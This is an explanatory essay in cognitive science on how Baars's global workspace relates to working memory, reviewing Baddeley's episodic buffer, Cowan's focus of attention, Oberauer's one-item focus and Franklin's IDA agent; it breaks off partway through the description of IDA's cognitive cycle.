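# The relation between the global workspace and working memory

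## Two concepts and five ways they could be related

Working memory is the capacity to hold information for a few seconds and manipulate it for a current task. Psychologists use the concept to explain how people reason, follow speech and do sums in their heads. The global workspace is a proposed mental system of small capacity whose current content becomes available to many specialised processes at once. The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars introduced it in the 1980s to explain consciousness. Both concepts concern a small amount of information that the mind keeps available and uses, and researchers disagree about whether the two refer to the same thing.

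### Working memory

Someone who hears a phone number and has no pen can silently repeat the digits to remember them for the half minute it takes to find one, unless a question interrupts the repetition. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) puts the limit of this kind of memory at about seven unrelated items, or about four when people cannot rehearse.

Remembering a string of digits until you find a pen only requires holding them in order, but reciting them backwards or adding up the last three requires manipulating them. In *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail*, a 2025–26 lecture at the Collège de France, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls the first ability short-term memory and reserves "working memory" for a store whose contents a person can manipulate. Other researchers use "working memory" for both.

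The best-known model of working memory came from asking what short-term memory is for. In *Working Memory*, Baddeley and Hitch (1974) filled people's short-term memory with irrelevant material and observed how this affected their thinking. In one experiment, twelve students judged whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" correctly described a pair of letters. With nothing else to do, they took 2.79 seconds on average. Saying "the" over and over raised this to 3.13 seconds, and repeating a random six-digit number raised it to 4.27, so most of the slowing came from storing the digits rather than from speaking. Yet the students could still reason, making errors on about 10 per cent of problems, compared with 8 per cent when they had nothing else to do. In another experiment, remembering one or two letters had no reliable effect.

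Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the store for digits is one part of a larger system. The phonological loop holds speech sounds and refreshes them by silent repetition. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations. The 1974 chapter only suggested a separate visual store, and the name came later. The central executive directs attention and controls the other parts. Baddeley added a fourth part, the episodic buffer, in 2000. In the phone number example, the executive sets up the rehearsal and the loop holds the digits. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, recall the original assumption that rehearsing a small load in the loop makes no demand on the executive. This would explain why people can think about something else while rehearsing.

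The model had no account of which of these operations are conscious. Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, treated this as a gap and proposed filling it with the global workspace.

### The global workspace

Baars began with a mismatch between the capacities of unconscious and conscious processing. The brain runs an enormous number of specialised processes in parallel and outside awareness, including those that parse grammar and keep the body upright. But a person who hears two stories at once, one in each ear, can follow only one. In global workspace theory, the unconscious processes compete, singly or in coalitions, to get their content into the workspace. The workspace then broadcasts the one winning content to all the processes, and any of them can use it.

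Baars illustrates this with the word "set", which a reader understands one way after "tennis" and another after "tools", with no sense of having looked anything up. Becoming conscious of the first word is enough for the reader to use a large unconscious knowledge of vocabulary to interpret the second. The broadcast sends a content everywhere, even when only a few processes need it. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, compare it to a fire alarm, which has to reach everybody because nobody knows beforehand who will need to respond.

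They also trace the term to artificial intelligence, where a global workspace was a fleeting memory that many specialised programs shared while they solved a problem together. So the idea involved some kind of memory from the start. Baddeley and Hitch also placed a "work space" at the core of their model, but theirs is a limited capacity that can be divided between storage and processing, and it involves no broadcast.

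Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned the psychological theory into one about neurons, the global neuronal workspace. In Dehaene and Naccache's (2026) restatement, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the workspace is a network of cells with long axons, spread through the brain but densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. When a stimulus becomes conscious, activity jumps at about 250 milliseconds to a sustained and widespread state, rather than simply growing with the strength of the stimulus. This state also amplifies the sensory activity that started the jump, which they call ignition. A stimulus too weak to cause ignition sets off a local wave of activity that soon dies away, and a stimulus exactly at the threshold causes ignition on some trials but not others. Experimenters can therefore look for ignition in a memory task at a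 known time and in roughly known places. Baars and colleagues, by contrast, do not commit to a dominant region.

### Access, experience and report

Two senses of "conscious" matter here, and they are usually distinguished in the way the philosopher Ned Block proposed. A person has conscious access to a content when it is available for report, reasoning and control of action. Phenomenal experience is what it is like to have a content in mind, such as how red looks, as opposed to the ability to say that the light is red. In describing Block's distinction, *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness* lists working memory, reasoning and planning among the systems that receive accessed information. On that account, access and working memory are connected by definition, before any experimental evidence is considered.

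Researchers usually test for access by asking people to report what they are aware of. Workspace theories explain why this should work, since a broadcast content reaches many processes, including, in humans, those that produce speech. Dehaene and Naccache therefore treat the ability to put a content into words as the key sign that it has entered the workspace. Baars accepts only reports that people make immediately and without distraction, and that an outside observer can check in some way.

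A report is weaker evidence about experience. Block holds that people experience more than the workspace can take in, and if he is right, an ordinary report will miss some of what they experience. In *The Global Workspace*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the evidence for this surplus has a simpler explanation, which is that people consciously perceive the gist of a scene and a few individual items, and the other items become conscious only if attention turns to them in time. Dehaene and Naccache's view also rules out a surplus, because they hold that being conscious of something consists only in its entering the workspace. The disagreement also matters for memory, because being able to report a remembered item does not by itself show that a person was experiencing it all along.

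### Five relations

The simplest view is that the two are identical. Carruthers writes of the global workspace "a.k.a. working memory", and equates phenomenal experience with a subset of its contents, the fine-grained perceptual ones. On this view, a phone number held in working memory is globally broadcast, and nothing can be in working memory without being conscious. Whatever neural activity marks conscious access should therefore last as long as the item stays in working memory, including during the delay between stimulus and response in a memory task. Carruthers accepts that a fragile, short-lived store contains things people are not conscious of, but he does not count that store as working memory.

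For Dehaene the workspace is the active part of working memory, and a person can report any item that is active there. Over a long delay, however, an item can go dormant, stored in temporary changes of synaptic strength without continued firing, and while dormant it is not conscious. The signs of access should therefore be able to disappear during the delay and return later with the memory intact, which could not happen if the workspace and working memory were identical. They should also return whenever the task requires the person to manipulate the item, because on Dehaene's account nobody can manipulate a dormant representation. Baars similarly compared working memory in 1997 to a theatre stage on which only one bright spot is conscious, so that most of working memory is unconscious at any moment. He gave the example of a person who says a word inwardly, lets it fade, and can still retrieve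 it about ten seconds later.

Baars and Franklin focus more on causation. They propose that the workspace drives working memory, with each conscious broadcast recruiting the unconscious routines that do the detailed work. This is meant to explain why people can accurately report every active step of a memory task, from taking in the item to rehearsing and recalling it, but not the details of how they searched their memory. With the phone number, inner speech produces the sound of the digits, the sound enters a buffer and becomes conscious, and that broadcast triggers the next repetition. The full cycle has nine steps. Only one such cycle can be conscious at a time, so each repetition takes up time when another cycle could have been conscious.

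On this view, a person who is busy rehearsing digits should be slower to notice a faint stimulus, or should miss it. This impairment should ease when rehearsal pauses, even though the digits remain in the buffer for a while. If working memory and the workspace were identical, the impairment should last as long as the digits remained in working memory. The prediction is hard to test cleanly because the experimenter has to know when someone is rehearsing, and rehearsal is silent.

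The relation can also run the other way, with working memory supplying candidates to the workspace. The clearest version is in the same article, which describes IDA, a software agent that the computer scientist Stan Franklin helped to build. IDA did the job of a personnel officer, assigning sailors to new tours of duty. Its "working memory" module contains only preconscious buffers for sounds, images and the like. Percepts arrive there first. Small programs then inspect the buffers for anything relevant or urgent and compete to bring it into the workspace. Contents that lose stay in the buffer for a time and can influence how the system interprets an ambiguous input that comes next. If human minds work like this, an unseen stimulus should regularly leave something in memory, and storage should come before conscious access even for stimuli that people see. Dehaene also allows an unseen stimulus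 to leave a small trace, but as the residue of a failed ignition, whereas in IDA the buffer is the normal route to consciousness.

Baars and Franklin can consistently hold both views, because buffers can supply what the workspace broadcasts, and the broadcast can start the routines that refill the buffers.

Finally, the two may be separate systems that usually work together. Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, describe one such proposal, Jacobs and Silvanto's "conscious copy" model, in which one representation, the memory trace, guides a person's answer and the experience of remembering depends on another. Working memory could then hold an unseen stimulus as it holds any other. Of the five views, only this one predicts that a person might hold and use such a stimulus, and perhaps manipulate it, with no sign of conscious access at any point between the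 flash and the response.

The experiment behind the proposal is suggestive at best. Participants remembered the tilt of a pattern, and on half the trials masked distractors appeared during the delay. Distractors with a very different tilt made the answers less accurate whether or not people saw them. The remembered pattern seemed less visible when the distractors were invisible, but the distractors' tilt did not affect how visible it seemed. Persuh and colleagues think a single representation could explain these results, because a distractor could shift the remembered tilt without making the memory less vivid, or make the memory less vivid while preserving enough information about the tilt to answer. They also point out that the remembered pattern was fully visible, so the experiment could not have revealed unseen content in working memory.

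### How much of the dispute is about words

Some of these positions are closer than they look, because their holders mean different things by "working memory". Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, cite an experiment in which participants who reported not seeing a striped pattern still recalled its orientation better than chance five seconds later. If "working memory" means any storage over seconds, and the participants' reports are accurate, this is unconscious working memory and the identity view is false. If the term covers only storage that a person can manipulate, the same result shows short-term memory without consciousness, which does not contradict the identity view.

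Dehaene has used "working memory" both ways. The 2017 paper he co-wrote has "working memory without consciousness" in its title, but in the conclusion of his later lecture he assigns the trace of an unseen stimulus to short-term memory. In the lecture he also defines working memory as active maintenance, then allows a working-memory representation to go dormant. Under a strict reading of that definition, dormant items are outside working memory, and Dehaene's view is hard to distinguish from Carruthers's. IDA causes a similar confusion, which Baars and Franklin warn readers about. The module that supplies the workspace with candidates corresponds to Baddeley's buffers, whereas the working memory that the workspace drives is the whole system, including the executive.

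A definition of working memory can settle in advance whether its contents are conscious. *The role of consciousness in the phonological loop* considers an operational definition under which an item is in working memory if the person can readily access and report it. Working memory then contains only conscious information by definition, so no experiment could find unconscious information in it. Persuh and colleagues avoid this by leaving consciousness out of their definition and defining working memory by its function, as the system that keeps stored information available for manipulation in a task.

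This definition still leaves much for experiments to decide, such as whether people can mentally rotate or reorder something they never consciously saw. Carruthers and Dehaene must both say that they cannot, at least until the thing becomes conscious. The view that there are two separate systems is compatible with either answer, which makes it harder to refute.

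## Baddeley's episodic buffer and conscious awareness

The episodic buffer is the part of Baddeley's four-part model that looks most like a global workspace. It is a small store that combines information from several sources, and Baddeley linked it to conscious awareness from the start. He added it mainly because people could evidently remember things that the other parts could not hold, rather than to explain consciousness.

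### What the older model could not hold

The 1974 chapter gave the central executive some storage, but Hitch and colleagues recall that Baddeley later dropped this and treated the executive as purely attentional. That left the loop and the sketchpad as the only stores. *The episodic buffer* (Baddeley, 2000) reviews the results that this arrangement could not explain.

People repeating back unrelated words begin to make mistakes after five or six, but they can manage 16 or more if the words form a sentence. Their knowledge of the language lets them group the words into larger units, or chunks, and the limit applies to the chunks. These chunks still have to be stored somewhere. The phonological loop alone could not be holding them, because the patient PV, whose loop had room for only one word, could repeat sentences of five words. Long-term memory alone could not be holding them either, because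 PV's seemed normal, yet she fell well short of the 15 or so words that healthy people recall. Baddeley thought a further store was the simplest explanation, but he did not rule out a complex interaction between the loop and long-term memory.

Written digits raise a similar problem. Repeating "the" aloud should keep them out of the phonological loop and ruin recall, but in a typical study it only reduces the span from seven digits to five. Patients who can repeat just one spoken digit can typically recall about four written ones. The sketchpad is unlikely to hold these digits, because it stores a single complex pattern well but a sequence badly.

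Baddeley's other main evidence came from amnesia. Clinicians often read out a paragraph containing 15 to 20 ideas and ask the patient to recall it immediately, then again after about 20 minutes of other activity. Severely amnesic patients all do badly after the delay, but some have almost normal immediate recall, far beyond what the loop can hold. Baddeley had first supposed that these patients were temporarily activating knowledge in long-term memory. He came to doubt that reactivating old knowledge could create anything new. His example was an elephant that plays ice hockey. A reader who has never met the idea can still work out how the elephant would hold the stick and whether it would do best in goal.

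The evidence from amnesia has held up less well than the evidence from sentences. Baddeley, Allen and Hitch acknowledge in *Investigating the episodic buffer* (2010) that only a few amnesic patients recalled prose well, even when tested immediately. Those patients tended to be highly intelligent, and later work found that other amnesic patients could not do it.

### What Baddeley says about awareness

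The episodic buffer is a temporary store of limited capacity. Its code has many dimensions, so it can hold sights, sounds and meanings together. Baddeley attributes the capacity limit to this code, because giving simultaneous access to so many kinds of information takes a lot of computation. The buffer binds the information into episodes, which are scenes or events integrated across space and sometimes time. Its name resembles "episodic memory", Endel Tulving's term for memory of past events, but the buffer keeps its contents only briefly and can survive in people whose episodic memory is badly damaged.

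Baddeley discusses consciousness only briefly in the paper. He suggests that the buffer is the crucial interface between memory and conscious awareness, which is "assumed to be the principal mode of retrieval from the buffer". The central executive retrieves information in the form of conscious awareness, and can then reflect on it and change it if necessary. Because the quoted claim is about retrieval, it leaves open whether an episode is conscious while it is stored in the buffer. The word "principal" also leaves room for some retrieval without awareness.

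Persuh and colleagues describe Baddeley's episodic buffer as a global workspace in Baars's sense, and take him to hold that the contents of visual working memory are always conscious. Baddeley's 2000 paper does not cite Baars, and its claim about retrieval is weaker than the view they attribute to him.

Earlier, Baddeley had connected consciousness with other parts of the model. His 1992 chapter with Robert Logie covered auditory imagery, in which the loop was supposed to do for imagined speech what the sketchpad does for visual images. His 1993 chapter, *Working memory and conscious awareness*, turned to the binding problem of how the brain combines features it processes separately, such as colour, movement and location, into coherent objects. He gave the central executive a crucial role in this. He later said he had neglected the fact that the executive had nowhere to store the combined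 result. His experiments with Jackie Andrade on the vividness of mental images pointed to the same gap, which the episodic buffer was meant to fill.

### Does binding need the executive?

In the 2000 version, information could enter the buffer from long-term memory or through the executive, but not directly from the loop or the sketchpad. Baddeley left those routes out for simplicity and expected experiments to show whether the model needed them. If the executive does the binding, keeping it busy should impair memory for combinations of features more than memory for the features themselves.

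In *Is the binding of visual features in working memory resource-demanding?*, Allen, Baddeley and Hitch (2006) tested this with colours, shapes and coloured shapes. Participants saw a small set of items, typically four, and then judged whether a single test item had been in the set. To remember coloured shapes, they had to remember which colour went with which shape. Meanwhile, they did a second task that occupied the executive, such as counting backwards or keeping six digits in mind. In the easier comparison condition, they typically just repeated a number, which uses speech in a similar way but needs little attention.

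The demanding tasks reduced accuracy, but no more for combinations than for single features. Hitch and colleagues later pooled five experiments of this kind, with 112 participants. The harder task reduced accuracy by 14 per cent for colours, 14 per cent for shapes and 12 per cent for combinations. The Bayes factor was 0.08, so the data were about twelve times as likely if the three losses were equal as if they differed. The analysis was a response to Nelson Cowan and others, who had argued that the loss is proportionally larger for combinations because people remember them less well to begin with. The disagreement is partly about scoring. Cowan's argument was based on hits minus false alarms, whereas Hitch and colleagues used the proportion of correct answers because hits minus false alarms can give extreme values for individual participants.

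One possible explanation was that vision binds the colour and shape of a single object automatically, without the executive. Baddeley and colleagues describe attempts to make the binding harder. In one, a row of colours appeared above a row of shapes and participants had to pair the neighbours. In another, the colours and shapes appeared one after the other. Both arrangements lowered accuracy, but a demanding second task still impaired memory for the pairings no more than memory for individual colours and shapes. The result was the same when people saw the shapes and heard the names of the colours.

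They also tested memory for sentences, where the binding is verbal. To limit the help from long-term memory, they made all the sentences from the same small set of words. This reduced the span to seven or eight words, about two more than for the same words in random order. While doing this task, participants monitored a stream of digits or locations for repeats at shorter or longer lags. Longer lags interfered more with recall, as expected if recall depends on the executive, but they interfered equally with sentences and random words.

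All of this evidence consists of failures to find a difference, but *The role of attention in binding visual features in working memory* (Brown and Brockmole, 2010) did find one. In younger and older adults, counting backwards reduced memory for combinations of colour and shape more than memory for single features. Still, the null result has recurred across many materials, in experiments sensitive enough to detect that the second task impaired memory overall. This is fairly good evidence that these simple kinds of binding make little extra demand on the executive. It is much weaker evidence about inventing a hockey-playing elephant, the sort of binding that first suggested an active buffer.

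### From passive store to "awareness buffer"

Baddeley and colleagues gave up the idea that the episodic buffer actively binds information. They came to describe it as an essentially passive store, like a computer screen, which holds a few chunks and makes them available to conscious awareness. Perception, language and long-term memory do the binding, and the results can reach the buffer without going through the central executive.

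Later experiments presented the coloured shapes one at a time. Counting backwards then harmed memory for the early shapes much more than for the last one. In *Attention and binding in visual working memory*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2019) found this pattern across eight experiments with 184 participants. An irrelevant shape shown just after the series instead mainly harmed memory for the most recent shapes. Hitch and colleagues infer that the latest object stays intact in the buffer, without help from the executive, until the next thing the person attends to displaces it. Older objects are in the sketchpad, where they gradually break up into separate features unless the executive refreshes them. When participants could earn extra points for remembering the first shape, they remembered it better, but the irrelevant shape now disrupted that memory too, as one would expect if they were deliberately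 keeping the first shape in the buffer.

In their fifty-year review, Hitch and colleagues make the buffer the hub of the model and equate it with the focus of attention, a concept also central to Cowan's rival theory. Their experiments suggest that it holds one or two items, though they note that others think it can hold more.

In April 2026, Allen, Baddeley and Hitch renamed the episodic buffer the "awareness buffer" in *Awareness as the heart of working memory*, and placed it at the focal point of working memory. They describe it as a store that "binds information" and as an interface that combines storage with executive manipulation and attentional control. This sounds more active than the 2010 comparison of the buffer to a computer screen, although the two descriptions are compatible if the buffer simply holds information once it is bound and the executive does the manipulating. The new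 name gives awareness more prominence than the binding experiments alone justify. Those experiments measured how accurately people remembered things they had plainly seen, and accuracy does not show whether a person was conscious of an item while remembering it.

### How well the buffer matches a workspace

The episodic buffer's capacity now matches the global workspace's more closely, as estimates of it have fallen from a few chunks to one or two objects. Baars's workspace broadcasts one content at a time, the one that wins the competition for access. Both the buffer and the workspace can take content from perception or memory, and a single item in either can combine a good deal of information.

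Stimuli also enter the buffer somewhat as they enter the workspace. In the experiments with irrelevant shapes, participants could mostly ignore a brown oval if the task did not use brown or ovals. They were worse at ignoring a green circle if the task used both green and circles, even when neither had appeared on that trial. So a stimulus can enter the buffer against the person's intentions, and the current task affects which stimuli do. Baars would expect something like this from competition for the workspace. Baddeley and colleagues explain it by an attentional gate that lets through anything with a feature relevant to the task. Their explanation does not require competing coalitions of processes.

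The connection with awareness depends on the version of the model. If people are conscious only of what is in the buffer, the older shapes in the sketchpad would be in working memory but outside awareness at that moment. So would a phone number in the phonological loop while the buffer holds something else. The workspace would then be only part of working memory, as in Baars's comparison with a theatre stage and its one bright spot. This is incompatible with Carruthers's view that the two are identical.

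Nothing in the model clearly corresponds to broadcast. The 2000 paper comes closest when it gives the buffer simultaneous access to many different codes, but this describes information from different systems coming together in one place. Broadcast would also require the combined result to go back out, even to processes not involved in the current task. The later hub has the right connections, since all the subsystems can reach it directly, but Baddeley, Allen and Hitch do not propose that each new content of the buffer goes to all of them. The binding experiments could not have detected broadcast, because they tested only memory for the items themselves. An experiment on broadcast would need to show that an object in the buffer affects some unrelated judgement, such as how a person understands an ambiguous word, and that an object in the sketchpad does not.

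The buffer's passivity does not weaken the comparison with Baars's workspace, which does no specialised work either. The buffer is passive in that the binding happens elsewhere. In *Psychologist Alan Baddeley on his own model of working memory*, Baddeley similarly describes it as a "passive screen" that shows the results of work done offscreen. He adds that it needs a basic level of consciousness and is unlikely to work fully in someone who is asleep. So the buffer may help determine what an awake person is aware of, but it does not explain why anyone is conscious.

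The screen metaphor also requires a viewer. In workspace theory the audience is the whole collection of unconscious processes, and none of them has to take in the entire scene. In Baddeley's model the viewer is the central executive, which he admits began as a homunculus, a little man in the head who ran everything the theory had not yet explained. If a content becomes conscious because the executive looks at it, we still need to explain how the executive can be aware of anything. Hitch and colleagues recognise this difficulty and hope to reduce it by explaining the executive's functions one at a time. Logie has suggested replacing the executive with many distributed processors that need no central control, which would bring the model closer to Baars's. Hitch and colleagues consider this premature, because it is far from clear how such a system could do everything the executive does, from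 shifting attention to setting goals.

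## Cowan's focus of attention as the conscious part of memory

The focus of attention, which Hitch and colleagues now equate with Baddeley's buffer, has been central to the psychologist Nelson Cowan's theory of memory since 1988. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture by one of his collaborators, describes Cowan's primary motivation as understanding consciousness.

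### The embedded-processes model

Cowan's model places short-term memory inside long-term memory, which holds everything a person has learned. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* quotes Cowan's 1988 claim that short-term storage "should be viewed as an activated subset of long-term memory". Active items are temporarily easier to retrieve, and a few of them are in the focus of attention. A shopper might be thinking about apples and bananas while the rest of the shopping list stays active.

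Active items outside the focus can fade with time or suffer interference from similar items, but there is no fixed limit on their number. The focus holds only about three to five chunks. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) adopts Baars's premise that only what is in the focus is "available to conscious awareness and report", and describes the focus as a global workspace. Someone who reads "dog" while hearing "cat" can easily tell that the words are related, because people can compare things they are conscious of at the same time.

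In *Theories of Consciousness from the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View*, Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use "working memory" to mean the focus of attention together with the rest of active memory. They describe active memory as "not consistently in consciousness". An item can therefore leave awareness and return without leaving working memory. This does not settle whether the item goes dormant while it is outside awareness.

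*The Relation Between Attention and Memory* (Cowan, Bao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on memory for things people barely attend to. Participants read a novel silently while occasional spoken syllables played, and had to recall the latest syllable when a light came on. They did much worse after ten seconds of silence than after one. When they also had to listen for one particular syllable, their memory did not fade over the ten seconds, although they detected that syllable only 60 per cent of the time. So a little attention was enough to prevent forgetting over that interval. The experiment does not show whether the readers were conscious of the other syllables as they played.

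The same review counts recently activated concepts as part of working memory. A word flashed too briefly to be seen can activate a concept and make a related word easier to retrieve. By this definition, working memory contains unconscious information, though Carruthers would exclude such a word because nobody is keeping it in mind for a task.

Norris (2019), in *Even an Activated Long-Term Memory System Still Needs a Separate Short-Term Store*, argues that activated long-term memory and a focus of attention cannot do everything short-term memory does. For example, activating someone's knowledge of the digit 3 does not record that it came both first and last in a phone number. Cowan answers that people rapidly learn new links between items and their positions, and that these links become part of active long-term memory. Norris thinks this learning and the pointers Cowan has added together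 amount to a separate short-term store. Even if Norris is right, the conscious part of memory could still be a small focus within that store.

Cowan proposed a way to distinguish his focus of attention from Baddeley's buffer. A momentary distraction should displace items from the focus, though people could soon retrieve them from active memory. The same distraction should disrupt items in a buffer less.

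### Measuring capacity

Researchers often measure capacity with a task by the psychologists Steven Luck and Edward Vogel. People see some coloured squares for a tenth of a second and then a blank screen for 0.9 seconds. The squares reappear, and people say whether one has changed colour. In one version, a circle marks the only square that might have changed. People can answer correctly by guessing, so Cowan and two co-workers derived a formula that corrects for guesses.

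Suppose a person remembers K of the N squares. The circled square is one of them with probability K/N, and the person then answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses "changed" with probability g. The hit rate H is the proportion of real changes that the person reports:

H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

The false-alarm rate F is the proportion of unchanged squares that the person reports as changed. These reports are all guesses:

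F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the guesses and leaves H − F = K/N, so

K = N(H − F)

With six squares, a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, K = 6 × (0.75 − 0.15) = 3.6. This person remembers 3.6 squares on average, and guesses "changed" 37.5 per cent of the time when the circle marks a forgotten square.

If K measures a fixed capacity, it should stay the same as the displays get larger. Cowan reports that K stayed fairly constant, at about 3.5, for displays of up to ten squares. Estimates from displays of four squares were slightly distorted because some people had nearly perfect scores.

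The formula assumes that people either remember a square or know nothing about it. In a rival model by Schurgin and colleagues, colours instead become gradually harder to tell apart in memory, and the number of items is only one of the causes. Cowan and colleagues reply that this gradual loss might come from the difficulty of attending to several items at once. They leave open whether the new model replaces the idea of capacity or complements it.

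K also measures how many items a person remembers. It measures how many they are conscious of only if all the remembered squares stay in the focus of attention until the test.

### The case for four chunks

The number four also appears in different kinds of tasks. In 1960 George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second, and people could report about four of the twelve. When a tone right after the flash indicated which row to report, they could report most or all of that row, so they must briefly have had access to many more than four letters. After a second the tone no longer helped. Cowan thinks the four letters people reported were in the focus of attention, and the others were in a sensory memory that fades.

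In another experiment, people played a rhyming game while ignoring lists of digits played through headphones. Occasionally the game stopped and they had to recall the latest list. Adults put about 3.5 digits in the right positions however long the list was, compared with 5.4 when they had been listening. Ignoring the digits had kept them from rehearsing or grouping them. Individual averages ranged from about two to almost six, so four is at best a typical value.

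The result also depended on the scoring. When a digit counted as correct in any position, adults recalled over 90 per cent of the digits in lists of four to six. Cowan concludes that the limit cannot simply apply to the digits, which may have been in active memory outside the focus. The limit may instead have applied to the links between digits and positions.

Chunking helps people remember letters as well as sentences. Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in a string of twelve letters has only four chunks to remember. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people recalled organised sets of up to 12 items very efficiently. The proposed explanation is that the focus holds a few pointers, which people use to retrieve whole groups from active memory.

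This makes the four-chunk limit hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any larger span to larger chunks. Researchers could identify the chunks independently, for example from pauses during recall, but Cowan acknowledges that few had tried. They can also test whether extra items come from long-term memory. People seem to have a larger capacity for meaningful objects than for simple ones, but in *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance* the two estimates converged when the same objects recurred across trials. The advantage had appeared because new objects on every trial let people rely on familiarity from long-term memory.

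A limit near four does not by itself show which part of memory imposes it. James Nairne and Ian Neath had people rate lists of words for pleasantness, and later asked them to put each list back in order from long-term memory. People succeeded half the time with lists averaging 3.75 words. Cowan replied that anything people deliberately recall must pass through the focus of attention, even when it comes from long-term memory. He was more confident that the limit exists than he was in his explanation of it.

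### Oberauer's one-item focus

The psychologist Klaus Oberauer accepts that a few items are especially accessible but thinks the focus contains only one. *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory?* describes how Oberauer turns Cowan's four-item focus into a "region of direct access", from which a narrower focus selects the item the person needs. The region has no fixed number of slots, but people can keep only a few items there because the bindings between the items' features interfere with one another.

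The main evidence is how long people take to use what they remember. In an experiment Oberauer published in 2002, people remembered two short sets of digits and did sums with the digits of one set while keeping the other for later. They were slower when the set in use was larger, but the size of the other set made no difference after they had about two seconds to put it aside. They were also slower when a sum used a different digit from the previous sum. If all the digits in use had been equally in focus, switching between them should not have taken extra time.

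Elinor McKone raised a similar objection in a commentary on Cowan's article. People recognised the most recent item fastest and were steadily slower for each of the three items before it. If all four had equal places in the focus, people should recognise them equally fast. Cowan replied that people might fill the focus only when the test item appears, usually but not always with the latest items. Averaged over many trials, this would look like a gradual slowing. His explanation fits Oberauer's results less well, because Oberauer's participants used the same small set of digits throughout.

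Cowan's own objection to a one-item focus is that people need to attend to two things at once to compare them. An advocate of the one-item focus could answer that people first combine the two into a single pair. More recently, Cowan and colleagues have treated the models as less opposed than they seem, because general interference between items could produce what looks like a limit on their number.

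### One content or four

Dehaene and Naccache hold that the workspace can attend to only "one representation at a time" and that human working memory has a capacity of three or four slots. If both figures are counts of the same kind of thing, the workspace and working memory cannot be identical.

The numbers may be counts of different things. Cowan faced a similar problem in 2000, because people can follow only one stream of information but can remember about four chunks. He took his solution from the psychologist George Mandler. Mandler wrote that in a park he might be conscious of four children playing hopscotch, but was unlikely to be conscious of an unrelated child, chess player, father and carriage at once. So the focus holds one coherent scene, which can have about four separate parts. The workspace could likewise broadcast one scene, such as a display of four squares. Dehaene and Naccache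 suggest something similar for language models, where many active concepts might form a single "state of mind".

This would preserve the identity view, but it needs a way to tell in advance what counts as a scene. Otherwise, any four things that people remember could be called a scene. Cowan suggested presenting a red light, a spoken word, a picture and a tone in rapid succession. He predicted that people would recognise each fairly easily but have great difficulty recalling their order, because the four do not form a coherent scene. He knew of no experiment that had tried this.

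Alternatively, the workspace might switch rapidly between items. Cowan discusses a proposal by John Lisman and Marco Idiart in which each item has its own burst of activity in a rhythm of 40 cycles per second, nested within a slower rhythm. If the slower rhythm has ten cycles per second, four bursts fit into each cycle. But Lisman and Idiart were trying to explain a capacity of seven, which fits a slower rhythm of 5.7 cycles per second, so the arithmetic is weak evidence for either number. A burst would last only 25 milliseconds, which seems too short for the sustained activity that Dehaene and Naccache associate with conscious access. People might instead refresh the items more slowly, one after another. At either speed, most of the items would be outside the workspace at any moment while remaining in working memory, so switching can explain the numbers only if we give up the identity view.

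The workspace could also be smaller than working memory. It might correspond to Oberauer's one-item focus, with the other accessible items outside it. But his response times measure how quickly people can use an item, and people might be conscious of several items while being ready to use only one. Cowan also makes the conscious part smaller than working memory, but his focus holds three to five chunks, so it matches a workspace with one content only if those chunks form a single coherent scene.

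Cowan no longer simply equates his focus of attention with the global workspace. Cowan and colleagues propose that the focus brings together information from across the brain in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. They contrast this with broadcasting information outwards. Activity in this area changes with memory load, and it also tracks which image people report seeing when each eye receives a different one. This is some support for a link between the focus and awareness, though an area that only directed attention might behave in the same way. The contrast with broadcasting is less sharp than it seems, because in their model the area also sends information out, including to the hippocampus for storage.

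Cowan used to think the capacity limit might reflect how many items people can keep in the focus continuously. In their review of attention and memory, he and his colleagues suggest that it may instead reflect how well people can briefly use the focus to encode a set of items and then move them into active memory, leaving attention free. Their evidence is that this ability changes from childhood to old age, while the amount people keep in the focus changes little. If they are right, someone with a K of 3.6 may be conscious of fewer than 3.6 squares during the delay, and the mismatch with a one-content workspace could come partly from counting squares that had already left the focus.

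## Baars and Franklin's model of conscious broadcast driving working memory

Baddeley and Cowan describe where conscious items sit within working memory, while Baars and Franklin are more interested in what consciousness does there. Baars stated the thesis in the title of his chapter in *Neural Basis of Consciousness* (2003), "Working Memory requires conscious processes, not vice versa". The title of the next chapter, "Working memory-based consciousness" by the book's editor Naoyuki Osaka, suggests the opposite dependence.

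### The argument from report

People can accurately report every active step of a memory task, and accurate report is the standard test of whether something is conscious. Baars and Franklin doubt that this is a coincidence and propose that the task depends on these conscious steps.

Some of these events have a sensory quality, such as the sound of inner speech, but others do not. For example, someone who intends to repeat a number later can report the intention without hearing or picturing anything. Baars and Franklin call such events "fringe conscious" and include them because people can report them accurately.

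Baars and Franklin propose that a broadcast reaches whichever unconscious routines can use a new number. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) extends this to a general rule that any task with unpredictable choice points needs a broadcast, while fully predictable tasks tend to drop out of consciousness with practice.

### The nine steps of IDA's cycle

Baars and Franklin worked out the details of their model using IDA, a software agent that assigned sailors to new posts. According to *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin, Baars and colleagues, 2005), the US Navy employed about 300 people full time to do this. IDA emailed sailors in ordinary English, negotiated with them about jobs, and performed as well as the human staff.

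Almost all the work in IDA is done by codelets, small programs that each perform one simple task. They correspond to the unconscious processes of global workspace theory. IDA repeatedly goes through a "cognitive cycle" of nine steps:

1. **Perception.** Codelets detect features in the input and activate matching nodes in a network of concepts. Activation spreads until the network settles, and the active nodes supply the interpretation.
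2. **Preconscious buffer.** The interpretation and some of the original data enter a buffer for sounds, images or other material.
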